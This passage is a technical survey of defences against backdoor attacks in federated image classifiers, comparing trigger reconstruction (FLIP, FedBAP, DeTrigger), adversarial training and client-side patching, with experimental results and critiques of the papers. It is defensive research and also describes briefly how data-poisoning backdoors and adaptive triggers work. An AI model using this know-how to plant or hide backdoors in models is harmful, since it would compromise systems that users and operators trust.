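Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is the loss on stamped images, measured against the candidate target, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on the unstamped images, measured against their true labels. This leaves 10 pairs for 10 classes and 100 pairs for 100 classes.

In effect, the client picks the target that the model most readily assigns to its stamped images. The formula's clean-accuracy term has the same value for every candidate target, so it cannot affect the choice, although the paper presents the formula as a balance between backdoor effectiveness and clean accuracy. The term also does not depend on the trigger, so it adds nothing to the gradient when the client optimises the pattern.

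That is a sensible choice in a backdoored model, where the attacker's target should be the easiest to reach from most classes. But the client needs at least a rough trigger for every candidate before it can compare them, so the saving comes only from abandoning most searches early. If it abandons them too early, the lowest loss may belong to a class that the model already confuses with the source. In Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, shirts could easily lead to T-shirts whether or not the model has a backdoor. (T-shirts were also the attacker's target in the paper's Fashion-MNIST test, so a mistake of this kind would have gone unnoticed.)

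FLIP builds its trigger by replacing pixels and penalises only the mask, so a covered pixel can take any colour without increasing the penalty. Client-side patching instead adds the pattern to the image and penalises the mask multiplied by the pattern, so a faint pattern over a large area can incur the same penalty as a bright one over a small area.

### Clients that lack some classes

To find a trigger that makes the model classify dogs as birds, a client needs pictures of dogs but not of birds, because it only has to read the model's score for "bird". A client can therefore search for triggers that target any of the model's labels, but only from classes it has pictures of.

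FLIP handles this with two versions of the search. If a client has more than five images of each class in a pair $(a,b)$, it searches in both directions at once. A batch contains images of both classes, and an indicator $p$ is 1 for images of $a$ and 0 for images of $b$:

$$x' = p\,\big[(1-m_0)x + m_0\delta_0\big] + (1-p)\,\big[(1-m_1)x + m_1\delta_1\big]$$

The first mask and pattern push images of $a$ towards $b$, and the second push images of $b$ towards $a$. Zhang and colleagues call this *symmetric* hardening. If the client has enough images of $a$ but not of $b$, it uses the *asymmetric* version, which searches only from $a$ to $b$.

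Clients will often need the one-way version. If 100 clients share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each holds 500 on average. At the usual Dirichlet setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, a client has about a one-in-four chance of holding five or fewer images of a given class, so it can search in both directions for only a little over half of the pairs.

If a trigger makes the model classify images of every class as birds, a search that starts from dog images should also find it, so clients without cat images can still help protect the cat class. If the trigger works only on cat images, only clients that have cat images can find it.

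Uneven data did not hinder FLIP in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 experiments on MNIST. After a single-shot attack, the attack success rate was 0.34% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 1.96% at $\alpha = 2.0$, where the data was more even. But the undefended attack was also weaker on uneven data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the trigger search works.

### How accurate the reconstruction has to be

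Zhang and colleagues compared random patterns, FLIP's reconstructed triggers and the attacker's own trigger under a single-shot attack on CIFAR-10. The random patterns failed to weaken the backdoor.

| Pattern stamped by honest clients | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 77.52% | 80.46% |
| Random shapes, white | 77.89% | 81.72% |
| Random shapes, coloured | 78.65% | 80.99% |
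| Trigger reconstructed by FLIP | 73.41% | 7.83% |
| The attacker's trigger | 76.98% | 2.64% |

Training on the reconstructed triggers removed most of the backdoor, and training on the real one removed only slightly more. The difference in clean accuracy is more striking. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points with the real trigger and by 4.1 with the reconstructed ones, which suggests that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy very little when clients know the trigger.

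The extra loss probably comes from mistaking natural features for triggers during the search. The smallest pattern that makes the model classify a deer as a horse may be a horse-like feature, such as the outline of a mane. A client that stamps this pattern on deer images and keeps the label "deer" trains the model to ignore a feature it needs to recognize real horses. The test does not separate this loss from the loss caused by inexact copies of the real trigger.

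The size of the attacker's trigger made little difference to how well FLIP worked in a test on MNIST with a single-shot attack. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the trigger to two, four, six and eight times its initial size. Without a defence, the attack on these larger triggers succeeded between 94% and 98% of the time. With FLIP it succeeded at most 0.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. At the initial size, the attack succeeded only 1.5% of the time even without a defence, so there was hardly any backdoor to remove. The penalty on large masks apparently did not weaken the defence, perhaps because part of a large trigger is enough to activate the backdoor.

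Other defences do depend on the strength of the trigger. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested defences for federated models that detect intrusions in network traffic. These defences use a small trusted dataset to score or filter clients, and they helped only against weak triggers. Against strong ones, the attack success rate stayed at about 95%. Tusar and Sazid concluded that knowledge of the trigger suppresses the backdoor and that scoring the clients' internal representations does not. This supports the case for reconstructing the trigger, although network traffic differs greatly from images.

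FLIP can use different methods to search for triggers. Zhang and colleagues replaced their original method with ABS, a backdoor scanner from 2019, and had each client reconstruct the ten most likely triggers in every round.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, FLIP's own search | Clean accuracy, ABS | Attack success, FLIP's own search | Attack success, ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 73.41% | 74.14% | 7.83% | 8.00% |
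| Continuous | 71.28% | 74.90% | 22.90% | 22.38% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ABS did less well after the single-shot attack because it looks only for small triggers, but the difference of 0.17 points is too small to need much explanation. A clearer difference is that ABS preserved 3.6 points more clean accuracy under continuous attack. They tested ABS only on CIFAR-10 because the released version was designed for colour images.

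### Pooling the clients' masks

In a newer method, *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), clients share part of what they find. Each client searches for a trigger for every possible label and keeps the smallest mask whose trigger makes the model predict the label on at least 90% of the client's images. The server averages the masks from all clients and sets each pixel to 1 if its average is at least 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. The resulting shared mask should mark the position of the attacker's trigger.

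Each client then fills this mask with its own pattern. This second search has no target label. The client compares the model's internal features just before the final layer, with and without the pattern, and makes the two as different as possible by minimising their cosine similarity:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{r(x')\cdot r(x)}{\|r(x')\|\,\|r(x)\|}$$

where $r$ denotes those features. The pattern therefore has to disrupt the model's view of the image without imitating the attacker's colours.

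Recovering the trigger's position mattered more than recovering its pattern. Yan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a fixed five-by-five-pixel trigger and ten malicious clients out of 100. The full method reduced the attack success rate, averaged over the last 20 rounds, from 97.9% to 1.6%. Filling the recovered mask with random values still reduced it to 2.3%. Random patterns had been useless in Zhang and colleagues' test, but those also had random shapes because there was no recovered mask. Yan and colleagues' results fit the linear argument, in which any bright pattern on the trigger's pixels lowers the weights that the attacker raised.

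FedBAP also increases the weight of the stamped images in the loss as training goes on. Finding the position was not enough without this step, and the attack still succeeded 97.3% of the time. Clean accuracy was 90.0% with the defence and 85.8% without it. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to the robustness of the training, but their clients also made ten passes over their data in each round on top of the usual two, which could explain much of it.

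The initial search takes a lot of computation. The published settings use 100 passes over the client's data for each label, for a total of 1,000 passes on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100. Clients do this only once, when the defence starts, but the algorithm requires all of them to take part, which is unrealistic for a large federation of phones. If the attacker later moves the trigger, the shared mask will mark the wrong place.

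Malicious clients can also submit false masks. If 40% of the clients send blank ones, a pixel survives only if its average in the honest masks is at least 0.83, so modest disagreement among honest clients would erase it. Yan and colleagues ran tests with 40% malicious clients, and attack success stayed below 6%, but these attacks manipulate training data, triggers or weights, not the masks. They also used stronger settings of the defence for the two more sophisticated attacks, although a real defender would not know which attack to expect.

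### Extracting triggers on the server

A server with a few clean images can look for triggers itself. In *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024), the server examines each client's model before averaging and calculates how every pixel of a clean image affects the score for each label. This takes a single backward pass through the network, without a long search.

The linear classifier shows why this can work. The gradient of the target's score minus the true label's score with respect to the image is the difference between two columns of $W$. It is the same for every image, and the inflated weights on the trigger pixels stand out in it. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the image, so DeTrigger averages over several images and keeps only the positive values above a threshold. It then refines the remaining pattern by stamping it on the images and repeating the calculation.

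DeTrigger uses *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, to decide which models have a backdoor. Compact patches have low total variation, while ordinary gradients look more like noise. Some honest models also fall below the threshold, so the server checks whether the extracted pattern changes their predictions. It then sets to zero the weights that respond most strongly to the pattern and averages the repaired models.

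For 50 client models, this took about 0.71 seconds per round on a desktop graphics card, while Neural Cleanse took 251 times as long, or about three minutes. The difference matters less when clients run the search, since each client inverts only the global model. Neural Cleanse averaged less than four seconds per model, although a phone would be slower.

The backdoor is also more visible at the server, which receives the malicious models before averaging dilutes them. But unlike FLIP's clients, the server needs access to the individual models, which secure aggregation prevents, and clean images of every class.

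DeTrigger extracted triggers made of scattered pixels less accurately than solid patches. It also failed to produce a clear pattern for a larger network on higher-resolution photographs. Removing the weights still worked in these cases, which is further evidence that a rough reconstruction can be enough to suppress the backdoor.

### Too few images, and triggers that are not patches

A search needs enough images to distinguish the trigger from a coincidental pattern. The pattern can change all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. With a handful of images, the optimiser can find a pattern that makes the model misclassify those particular images but has nothing to do with the backdoor. In tests by Lee and colleagues, their gradient method, DeTrigger, blocked about 60% of attacks with one clean image and noticeably more with ten. FLIP's minimum of six images per class falls within this range,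 but an optimiser with thousands of values to adjust may need more images than a method that averages gradients.

In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), users plant backdoors in their own data so that they can later check whether a company has deleted it. A dishonest company tries to remove the backdoors by running Neural Cleanse separately on individual users' data. This made the backdoors less successful, but it worked less well on complex images and when more users had planted backdoors. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it also lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 72%. The setting only loosely resembles federated learning, because the company searched data that contained the triggers, whereas honest clients have only clean images.

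The same study left out its text dataset because Neural Cleanse needs gradients with respect to the input, and words do not change in small steps. The search described here therefore cannot run directly on keyboard prediction.

The formula for stamping also assumes a fixed patch. Zhang and colleagues left triggers based on reflections, combinations of ordinary objects and changes in internal features to future work. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that existing searches miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole picture, which no small mask can reproduce. Other attacks generate a different trigger for every image, so there is no common pattern to find. *Sniper Backdoor* did not test Neural Cleanse against these attacks. Some attackers keep adjusting the trigger as the model changes, and one such attack completely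 defeated FLIP in Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

A client's search can also work poorly when its images are of a different kind from the trigger images. In *FedTracker* (2022), the backdoor is a deliberate watermark that proves who owns a federated model, and its trigger images consist of noise. Neural Cleanse lowered the watermark's accuracy only to about 70%. *FedTracker* suggests that searching with natural photographs has little effect on a backdoor that responds to noise.

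In the extreme case, a backdoor has no trigger. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) describe backdoors that make a model misclassify one or a few specific, unmodified images. A client could notice the attack only if it had one of those images, and it could not imitate the attack by stamping a pattern on its other images.

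## Training on general perturbations instead of reconstructed triggers

Trigger inversion can fail if a client has too few images or the trigger is not a small patch. The client can still train against the backdoor without knowing what the trigger looks like or which label it targets. It changes each image in whatever way most raises the model's loss, up to a size limit, and trains on the result with the correct label. This is adversarial training in the older sense, and the size limit $\epsilon$ in its min-max objective is called the *budget*. The changes help only if they affect the same weights as the trigger.

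### Projected gradient descent

A client cannot find the worst change exactly for a deep network, so it approximates it in small steps. *Projected gradient descent* (which climbs the loss, despite its name) works as follows:

1. The client adds a small random change to the image $x$ to get $x'$.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of $x'$.
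3. It moves each pixel by a fixed step $a$ in the direction that raises the loss: $x' \leftarrow x' + a\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x'}\ell)$.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the client moves it back to that limit. It also keeps all pixels within the valid range of brightness. This is the projection.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and then trains on $x'$ with the true label.

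For CIFAR-10, *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) used a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and five steps of 2 levels each. Five steps could change a pixel by 10 levels, but the projection limits the change to 8.

The earlier linear example, in which a trigger pixel with the value 1 makes the model classify a 7 as a "2", shows why this budget is too small for a bright patch. With a budget of 8/255, the client can raise the pixel only to 0.03. If nothing else changes, the gradient for the pixel's weight towards "2" is about 0.0007, compared with 0.993 when the client stamps the pixel at full strength. With a budget of 0.3, which Weng and colleagues used for MNIST, the gradient is 0.064, about a fifteenth of its value with the full stamp.

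A limit on each pixel (the $L_\infty$ norm) spreads the change across the whole image. The client can instead limit the overall length of the change (the $L_2$ norm), which allows large changes to a few pixels. Suppose the image in the example has a hundred other pixels that can each close the gap by 0.5. The most effective change of length 1 raises the trigger pixel to 0.87 and moves each of the others by 0.05.

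### One perturbation for many images

A trigger is one pattern that works on many images, so a client can search for a perturbation with the same property. Instead of a separate change for each image, it looks for a single $\delta$ that most raises the average loss of the model $f_w$ over all its $n$ images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

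The steps are the same, except that the client averages the gradient over its images before each move. Averaging again favours patterns that work on every image, as a trigger does.

This resembles trigger inversion without a mask or a target label, but it needs only one search instead of one for each label or pair of labels. However, models without a backdoor can have weaknesses that many images share, and the client cannot tell whether it has found one of these or the trigger.

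### Whether ordinary adversarial training helps

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a backdoor easier to plant. They used *clean-label* attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class and doesn't change any labels. With the trigger on 5% of the training images, adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 17% to 67% on MNIST, from 64% to almost 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 4% to 65% on ImageNet. Even with a single-pixel trigger, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 31% to 70%.

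Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches the model to ignore faint features, which small perturbations can change, and to rely on conspicuous ones. A bright sticker that always appears with the same class is conspicuous, and perturbations of at most 8 brightness levels cannot erase it.

NeurIPS's meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) suggested presenting the result more narrowly, as a tendency of robust models to pick up triggers that match the class. One NeurIPS reviewer considered the analysis of the causes too preliminary. The paper's results also show that robustness is not the only thing that can strengthen a backdoor. A CIFAR-10 network with layers that smooth its internal features, but without adversarial training, had no adversarial robustness, and the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time.

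Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the budget and the type of perturbation. Besides changes in brightness, they tried *spatial* perturbations, which bend the image by shifting its pixels slightly. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results from both studies.

| Study | Trigger | Perturbation in training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
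|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 3×3 patch, clean-label | None | 90.0% | 64.1% |
| | | Brightness, 8/255 | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | 3×3 patch, clean-label | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| | | Brightness, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| | | Brightness, 16/255 | about 70% | close to 0% |
| | | Spatial, 0.025 | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| | Faint picture over the whole image | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
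| | | Brightness, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Where their settings overlap, both studies find that small changes in brightness do not remove a patch trigger. Gao and colleagues also find that a larger perturbation budget removes it but greatly lowers clean accuracy, and that spatial perturbations remove it with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Small changes in brightness are enough to remove triggers that cover the whole image. This fits the linear argument, because a faint whole-image trigger changes each pixel by only a few times the budget, whereas a patch can change a pixel by the full range.

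Limiting the overall length of the change did not help against patches either. The largest limit that Gao and colleagues tried was about 2, but changing each of the 27 colour values in a 3×3 patch by half the brightness range already gives a length of 2.6.

Random perturbations were much less effective than adversarial ones at removing the backdoor. At about 84% clean accuracy, random spatial distortion left the attack success rate at 45%, compared with 3% for adversarial distortion.

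The question was not settled by 2024, when *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summed up five studies with the observation that robust models "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks". (Gao and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Geiping and colleagues as an earlier attempt with unsatisfactory results.)

### Combining two kinds of perturbation

Defenders do not know the trigger's type in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial and brightness perturbations. On average across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate fell to 5.5%, but clean accuracy dropped by almost 20 points, to 56%.

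In their journal version, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, found that a little random noise recovers some of this loss. Replacing a tenth of the adversarial change with a random one raised clean accuracy by one or two points and hardly affected the defence. Replacing four tenths usually ruined it. (The printed formula for the combined method adds the change in brightness to the original image, which would discard the spatial change. It should add it to the spatially altered image, as the accompanying text describes.)

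The combination also became less reliable as the attacker poisoned more data. When 5% or 10% of the training images carried the trigger, the combination reduced the attack success rate considerably but did not remove the backdoor. Federated attacks easily reach 5%. In Yan and colleagues' tests of FedBAP, for example, 10% of the clients are malicious and poison half of their images, so 5% of the federation's images carry the trigger.

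### Why these results may not carry over to honest clients

Weng et al. and Gao et al. trained a single model on one dataset that already contained the poisoned images, but honest clients in a federation have only clean images.

This probably makes spatial perturbations less useful. Gao and colleagues suspect that they work by distorting the trigger in poisoned images, so that the model never learns a stable pattern, but honest clients have no poisoned images. If the trigger occupies a blank margin, slightly bending a clean digit leaves that margin blank, and by the linear argument the trigger's weights then receive no gradient. Changing the brightness does alter the margin, so it may work better for honest clients, even though it worked less well than spatial perturbations against patches in centralised training.

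The harm that Weng and colleagues found may also matter less in a federation. In a clean-label attack, the rest of the image already predicts the label, so learning the trigger does little to improve an ordinary model's predictions. Most attacks on federated models also change the labels, so only the trigger predicts the wrong label. Without a defence, these attacks often succeed almost every time, so adversarial training can hardly increase their success rate.

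### Adversarial unlearning

*Adversarial unlearning* applies the same idea to a model that already has a backdoor. The defender uses a small clean dataset to find perturbations that cause the finished model to make mistakes, then trains the model on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels. This works if the perturbations exploit the backdoor. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* proves that they largely do for logistic regression, under the assumptions described earlier.

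The best-known method is I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021). It searches for one perturbation $\delta$ that works on many images, but it also takes into account that the best perturbation changes when the weights do. If $H(\delta,w)$ is the average loss on the perturbed images and $\delta(w)$ the perturbation found for weights $w$, the full gradient is

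$$\frac{dH}{dw} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial w} + \left(\frac{d\delta}{dw}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial H}{\partial \delta}$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. At an exact maximum inside the budget, $\partial H/\partial\delta$ is zero and the second term disappears. A search that stops after a few steps has not reached a maximum, so the second term can improve the direction of the update.

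Many perturbations exploit weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, and training against them lowers accuracy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023). They keep a frozen copy of the backdoored model and look for perturbations that make both the copy and the model under repair give the same wrong label. Both models also give the same wrong label to images containing the trigger, as long as the backdoor survives. They then train the model under repair to give the perturbed images the correct label, or at least a different label from the copy's.

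An honest client could run either method on its own data, but each client would find a different perturbation. Let $H_i$ be the average loss on client $i$'s perturbed images and $q_i$ its share of the data. Then

$$\max_{\delta}\sum_i q_i H_i(\delta) \;\le\; \sum_i q_i \max_{\delta_i} H_i(\delta_i)$$

The left side is the loss from the best single perturbation for the whole federation, and the right side is the loss when each client finds its own. They differ because a client can find patterns that fool the model only on its own images. The difference can be large when the clients' data is uneven, and clients may then spend much of their training on these local patterns.

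To find a shared perturbation, the clients could send the server their gradients with respect to $\delta$, and the server could average them before each step. The server needs only the sum of the gradients, so this is compatible with secure aggregation, but the clients and server must exchange messages at every step of the search.

A continuous attack also complicates shared adversarial unlearning, because the frozen copy comes from a finished model while the federation's backdoor keeps changing. A client could copy the global model again each round, but the copies would contain less of the backdoor as the repair progressed and eventually provide little guidance.

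### FedBAP: a shared position with a general pattern

FedBAP combines the two kinds of training input. It uses trigger inversion to find its shared mask, but fills the mask with a general pattern that does not target any label. Yan and colleagues call the result a *benign adversarial perturbation*.

In each round after the defence starts, an honest client first trains on its images with this pattern stamped on them, using the loss

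$$c_t\,\ell\big(f(x'),\,y\big)$$

It then trains on the unstamped images as usual. The server sets the factor $c_t$, which gives the stamped images more influence. Without it, the defence would weaken over time, because the model learns to ignore the pattern and the loss falls, while malicious clients keep renewing the backdoor.

Clients report their average loss on the stamped images, and the server updates the factor:

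$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{s\,\beta_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the ratio of this round's loss to the previous round's, $\beta_t$ is the average of the recent ratios, and $s$ is a fixed step size. If the loss falls to a quarter of its previous value in one round after a stable period, the factor rises by $2s$ instead of $s$.

Every term in the rule is positive, so the factor can never fall, although Yan and colleagues describe the rule as keeping the perturbation within a desirable range. When the loss is steady, the factor rises by about $s$ per round. At the default step size of 1, it would grow by roughly 100 over the 100 rounds in which the defence was active.

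The step size therefore needs careful tuning. With 40% malicious clients and an attack that adapts its trigger to the global model, the backdoor returned during training at step sizes below 3. A step size of 3 kept the attack success rate below 5%, but at 4 clean accuracy fell noticeably. A real defender would have to choose the step size without being able to measure the attack success rate.

### FedBAP's results

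The main experiments used 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The server drew ten clients at random in each of 200 rounds, and the defence started at round 100. Yan and colleagues tested three attacks. BadNets uses a fixed patch as its trigger, LP poisons only the few layers that matter most for the backdoor, and A3FL keeps adapting its trigger to the global model.

They compared FedBAP with FLIP and five forms of robust aggregation. Krum and MultiKrum keep the updates that lie closest to the others, FLTrust compares updates with one that the server trains on clean data, RLR reduces the learning rate where clients disagree, and FLAME combines clustering, clipping and noise. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with uneven data and a ResNet-18 network, averaged over the last 20 rounds:

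| Defence | Attack success, BadNets | Attack success, LP | Attack success, A3FL | Clean accuracy, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.88% | 91.29% | 100% | 85.77% |
| Krum | 1.27% | 93.96% | 10.42% | 44.00% |
| MultiKrum | 56.08% | 20.53% | 99.71% | 78.84% |
| FLTrust | 88.57% | 29.26% | 100% | 77.89% |
| RLR | 70.32% | 3.63% | 97.64% | 79.55% |
| FLAME | 93.39% | 95.61% | 100% | 78.00% |
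| FLIP | 4.37% | 8.60% | 100% | 85.95% |
| FedBAP | 1.55% | 2.26% | 2.40% | 89.98% |

Attack success rates under FedBAP also stayed below 3% on CIFAR-100 and with another network, VGG-19. The paper's abstract gives much smaller reductions for BadNets and LP, between 0.2 and 6.3 points, because it compares FedBAP with FLIP rather than with an undefended model.

For BadNets and LP, FedBAP's main advantage over FLIP is stability. On CIFAR-100 with BadNets, the attack success rate under FLIP averaged 5.9% over the last 20 rounds but reached 82% in the worst round. The highest rate under FedBAP was 1.1%. Such peaks matter if the server releases the model after a bad round.

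The large difference is under A3FL, where FLIP failed completely. A defence based on position would have an advantage if the trigger's colours change while its position stays the same, but Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used the FLIP implementation that accompanied the LP attack, so a problem with that code could have affected the comparison.

The gain in clean accuracy is less consistent than it appears in the table. On Fashion-MNIST with 30% malicious clients, FedBAP kept attack success below 0.5% against BadNets, A3FL and another attack, CerP. But its clean accuracy under BadNets was 90.8%, compared with 92.5% without a defence. FLIP kept clean accuracy at 91.9% under BadNets and reduced attack success to 1.2%, although it failed against CerP.

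### Whether robustness spreads between clients

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so a federation might want only its more powerful devices to do it. The other clients would benefit if robustness survived averaging. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, assume that it does, citing earlier work rather than measuring it. Every client in their defended training used adversarial examples, so they had no comparison group that trained without them. Their study also concerns adversarial examples at prediction time, not backdoors.

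It does show that robustness suffers when data is unevenly distributed across clients. Under one of the four attacks tested, a VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary federated adversarial training correctly classified 82% of the perturbed images when the data was evenly distributed, but only 48% when it was not. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell much less, from 94% to 86%. Clients made three local passes per round in the uneven case and one in the even case, which may account for part of the gap.

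Xiong and colleagues also studied whether perturbations made for one client's model fool another's. The perturbations worked less well the further apart the two models' weights were. The difference in the two models' losses tended to grow with the difference in the clients' class mixes, with correlations above 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. These results give some support to sharing perturbations early in a round, when all clients still have nearly the same model. Their theorem is less informative because, as printed, it adds up the differences between two sets of class shares before taking the absolute value, and that sum is always zero.

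The earlier linear illustration suggests that clients who train only on clean images dilute the repair of a backdoor. If three of ten clients train against the trigger and the other seven train only on clean images, the average push against the trigger's weight is $0.3h$. The seven can undo the repair only if their own images use the trigger's pixels, as photographs usually do. Malicious clients can also undo robustness deliberately.

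### Choosing the training input

Reconstructed triggers are the better choice when clients have enough images and the search finds a small mask that works on nearly all of them. A full-strength copy of a patch produces a much larger gradient than a faint perturbation does. FLIP's results also come from actual federations. FedBAP suits cases where the trigger's colours may change but its position stays fixed, if all clients can join the initial search.

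If the search finds no small mask, the trigger may cover the whole image, and small changes in brightness are then the most promising option. The evidence for them comes from centralised training, so a federation should test them on backdoors it plants itself. Spatial perturbations make most sense when honest clients may have unknowingly collected poisoned images, for example from the web.

Clients can also train on general perturbations first and then on reconstructed triggers. Weng and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse worked better on adversarially trained models. After an attack with a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate to 1.2% on an adversarially trained model and to 39% on an ordinary one. The attack on the ordinary model used changed labels, while the attack on the adversarially trained model was a clean-label attack, so adversarial training may not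 explain the whole difference.

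## Running the defence during and after federated training

Honest clients that have suitable training inputs must also choose when to train on them. In FLIP, they train on them in every round, while malicious clients may still be sending updates. In client-side patching, they only collect triggers during the rounds and train on them once at the end.

### Hardening in every round

FLIP changes what honest clients do between receiving the global model and returning it. The server's work stays the same:

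1. The server picks clients at random and sends them the current global model.
2. A client that takes part for the first time runs the warm-up search, stores its table of class distances and selects the most promising pairs of labels. A client that has taken part before reads the pairs from its table.
3. The client searches the model it has just received for a trigger for each selected pair, in one or both directions depending on which images it has.
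4. It stamps these triggers on its own images and keeps the correct labels.
5. It trains on the stamped and unstamped images together and returns the resulting weights.
6. The server averages all the weights it receives, including those from malicious clients, and starts the next round.
7. Once in use, the model gives no answer if its highest predicted probability is below the confidence threshold.

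The server never needs to look at an individual update, so the schedule is compatible with secure aggregation.

The pseudocode starts the defence in the first round, but in their experiments Zhang and colleagues started both the attack and the defence only after the model had converged. A half-trained model confuses many classes anyway, so an early search for a backdoor would probably find ordinary weaknesses more often.

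Each client needs to train only occasionally. Six honest clients took part in each round, so if 96 of the federation's 100 clients were honest, each would train about once every 16 rounds, or roughly four times in 60 rounds. Zhang and colleagues measured the result after at least that many rounds. FLIP has no rule for stopping. Honest clients cannot tell whether an attack has ended, so they kept hardening the model even after a single-shot attack.

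### Searching during training and patching at the end

*Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, which Borja Molina-Coronado published in December 2024, separates the search from the repair:

1. In each round, the server sends the global model to the selected clients.
2. For each class it holds, an honest client picks the most likely target label and optimises a small pattern that pushes its images of that class to the target.
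3. The client trains on its ordinary images and returns its update, and the server averages the updates. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until federated training ends.
4. Each honest client stamps its patterns on images of the classes they belong to and keeps the correct labels.
5. It fine-tunes the final global model on its clean images $D$ and its stamped images $D^p$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{|D^p|}\sum_{(x',y)\in D^p}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

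Each sum has its own average, so the stamped images count as much as the clean ones even if the client has fewer of them. (The printed rule for averaging subtracts the clients' updates from the global model, although it defines an update as the local model minus the global one. A working version has to add them.)

Unlike FLIP's schedule, waiting until training ends ensures that no further malicious updates arrive to offset the repair, much as after a single-shot attack. But the backdoor stays in the model until then, and training may never end for an application such as keyboard prediction, where the provider keeps training the model while people use it.

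### What happens to the patched copies

Fine-tuning leaves each honest client with its own patched copy of the global model. Molina-Coronado describes this step both as "patching the models of benign clients" and as "applied to the global model", but describes no further round of averaging. If only the clients' copies are patched, the federation has no clean shared model at the end.

If the copies stay on the clients' devices, each honest client protects only itself, and the server's model keeps the backdoor. Anyone who later downloads that model gets the backdoor, including customers who never took part in the training. A client with few images would also have to rely on its own poor reconstruction of the trigger, without help from clients that have more.

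If the server averages the copies, the global model does change, but malicious clients can take part in the last round as well. In the earlier linear example, a triggered 7 scores 9 for "2" and 4 for "7", a gap of 5. Suppose each honest client trains until it has shifted this gap by 6, so that its own copy outputs "7". If four of ten clients are malicious and return the model unpatched, the average shifts the gap by only 3.6. The global model still scores "2" higher by 1.4 and gives it a probability of 80%. Honest clients would have to shift the gap by more than 8.3 for the global model to output "7", and by more still if the malicious clients scaled up their updates.

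The patched copies probably stay on the clients. Molina-Coronado argues that the patching information remains private on the honest clients, so attackers cannot target areas that the patch does not cover. A server that averaged the copies and sent out the result would give the attackers the patched model to study. The results also suggest that the copies stay local. Model replacement succeeded at most 6.4% of the time after patching, although 40% of the clients were malicious and could probably have restored the backdoor by sending scaled updates in a final average. A simulation could also average only the honest copies, but a real server does not know which ones they are.

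The published success rates are therefore good evidence that an honest client can repair its own copy of the model, but much weaker evidence that the global model recovers. To repair the global model, the server could add several rounds in which clients patch their copies and the server averages them, a schedule close to FLIP's.

A newer client-side method, *Fed-CBE* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), repairs the model during the training rounds. Clients periodically reset some of the model's layers, alternating between layers, to break up backdoors that attackers build over many rounds. They also train the model to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong labels, so that none of them stands out, and use their own earlier models as teachers to restore clean accuracy. They don't need to reconstruct the trigger. Resetting is relevant to the linear argument because it can erase weights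 that clean images would never change. Li and colleagues report attack success near zero in most settings.

### FLIP under continuous attack

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test in 2022 with 100 clients. As described earlier, four of the ten clients in each round were malicious. Each client made five passes over its data. They used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

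The table compares FLIP with four of the nine aggregation rules tested. Median takes the middle value of each weight across the clients, and RFA replaces the average with a geometric median, which limits the influence of outliers. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 / 98.71 | 99.99 / 80.35 | 84.73 / 77.83 |
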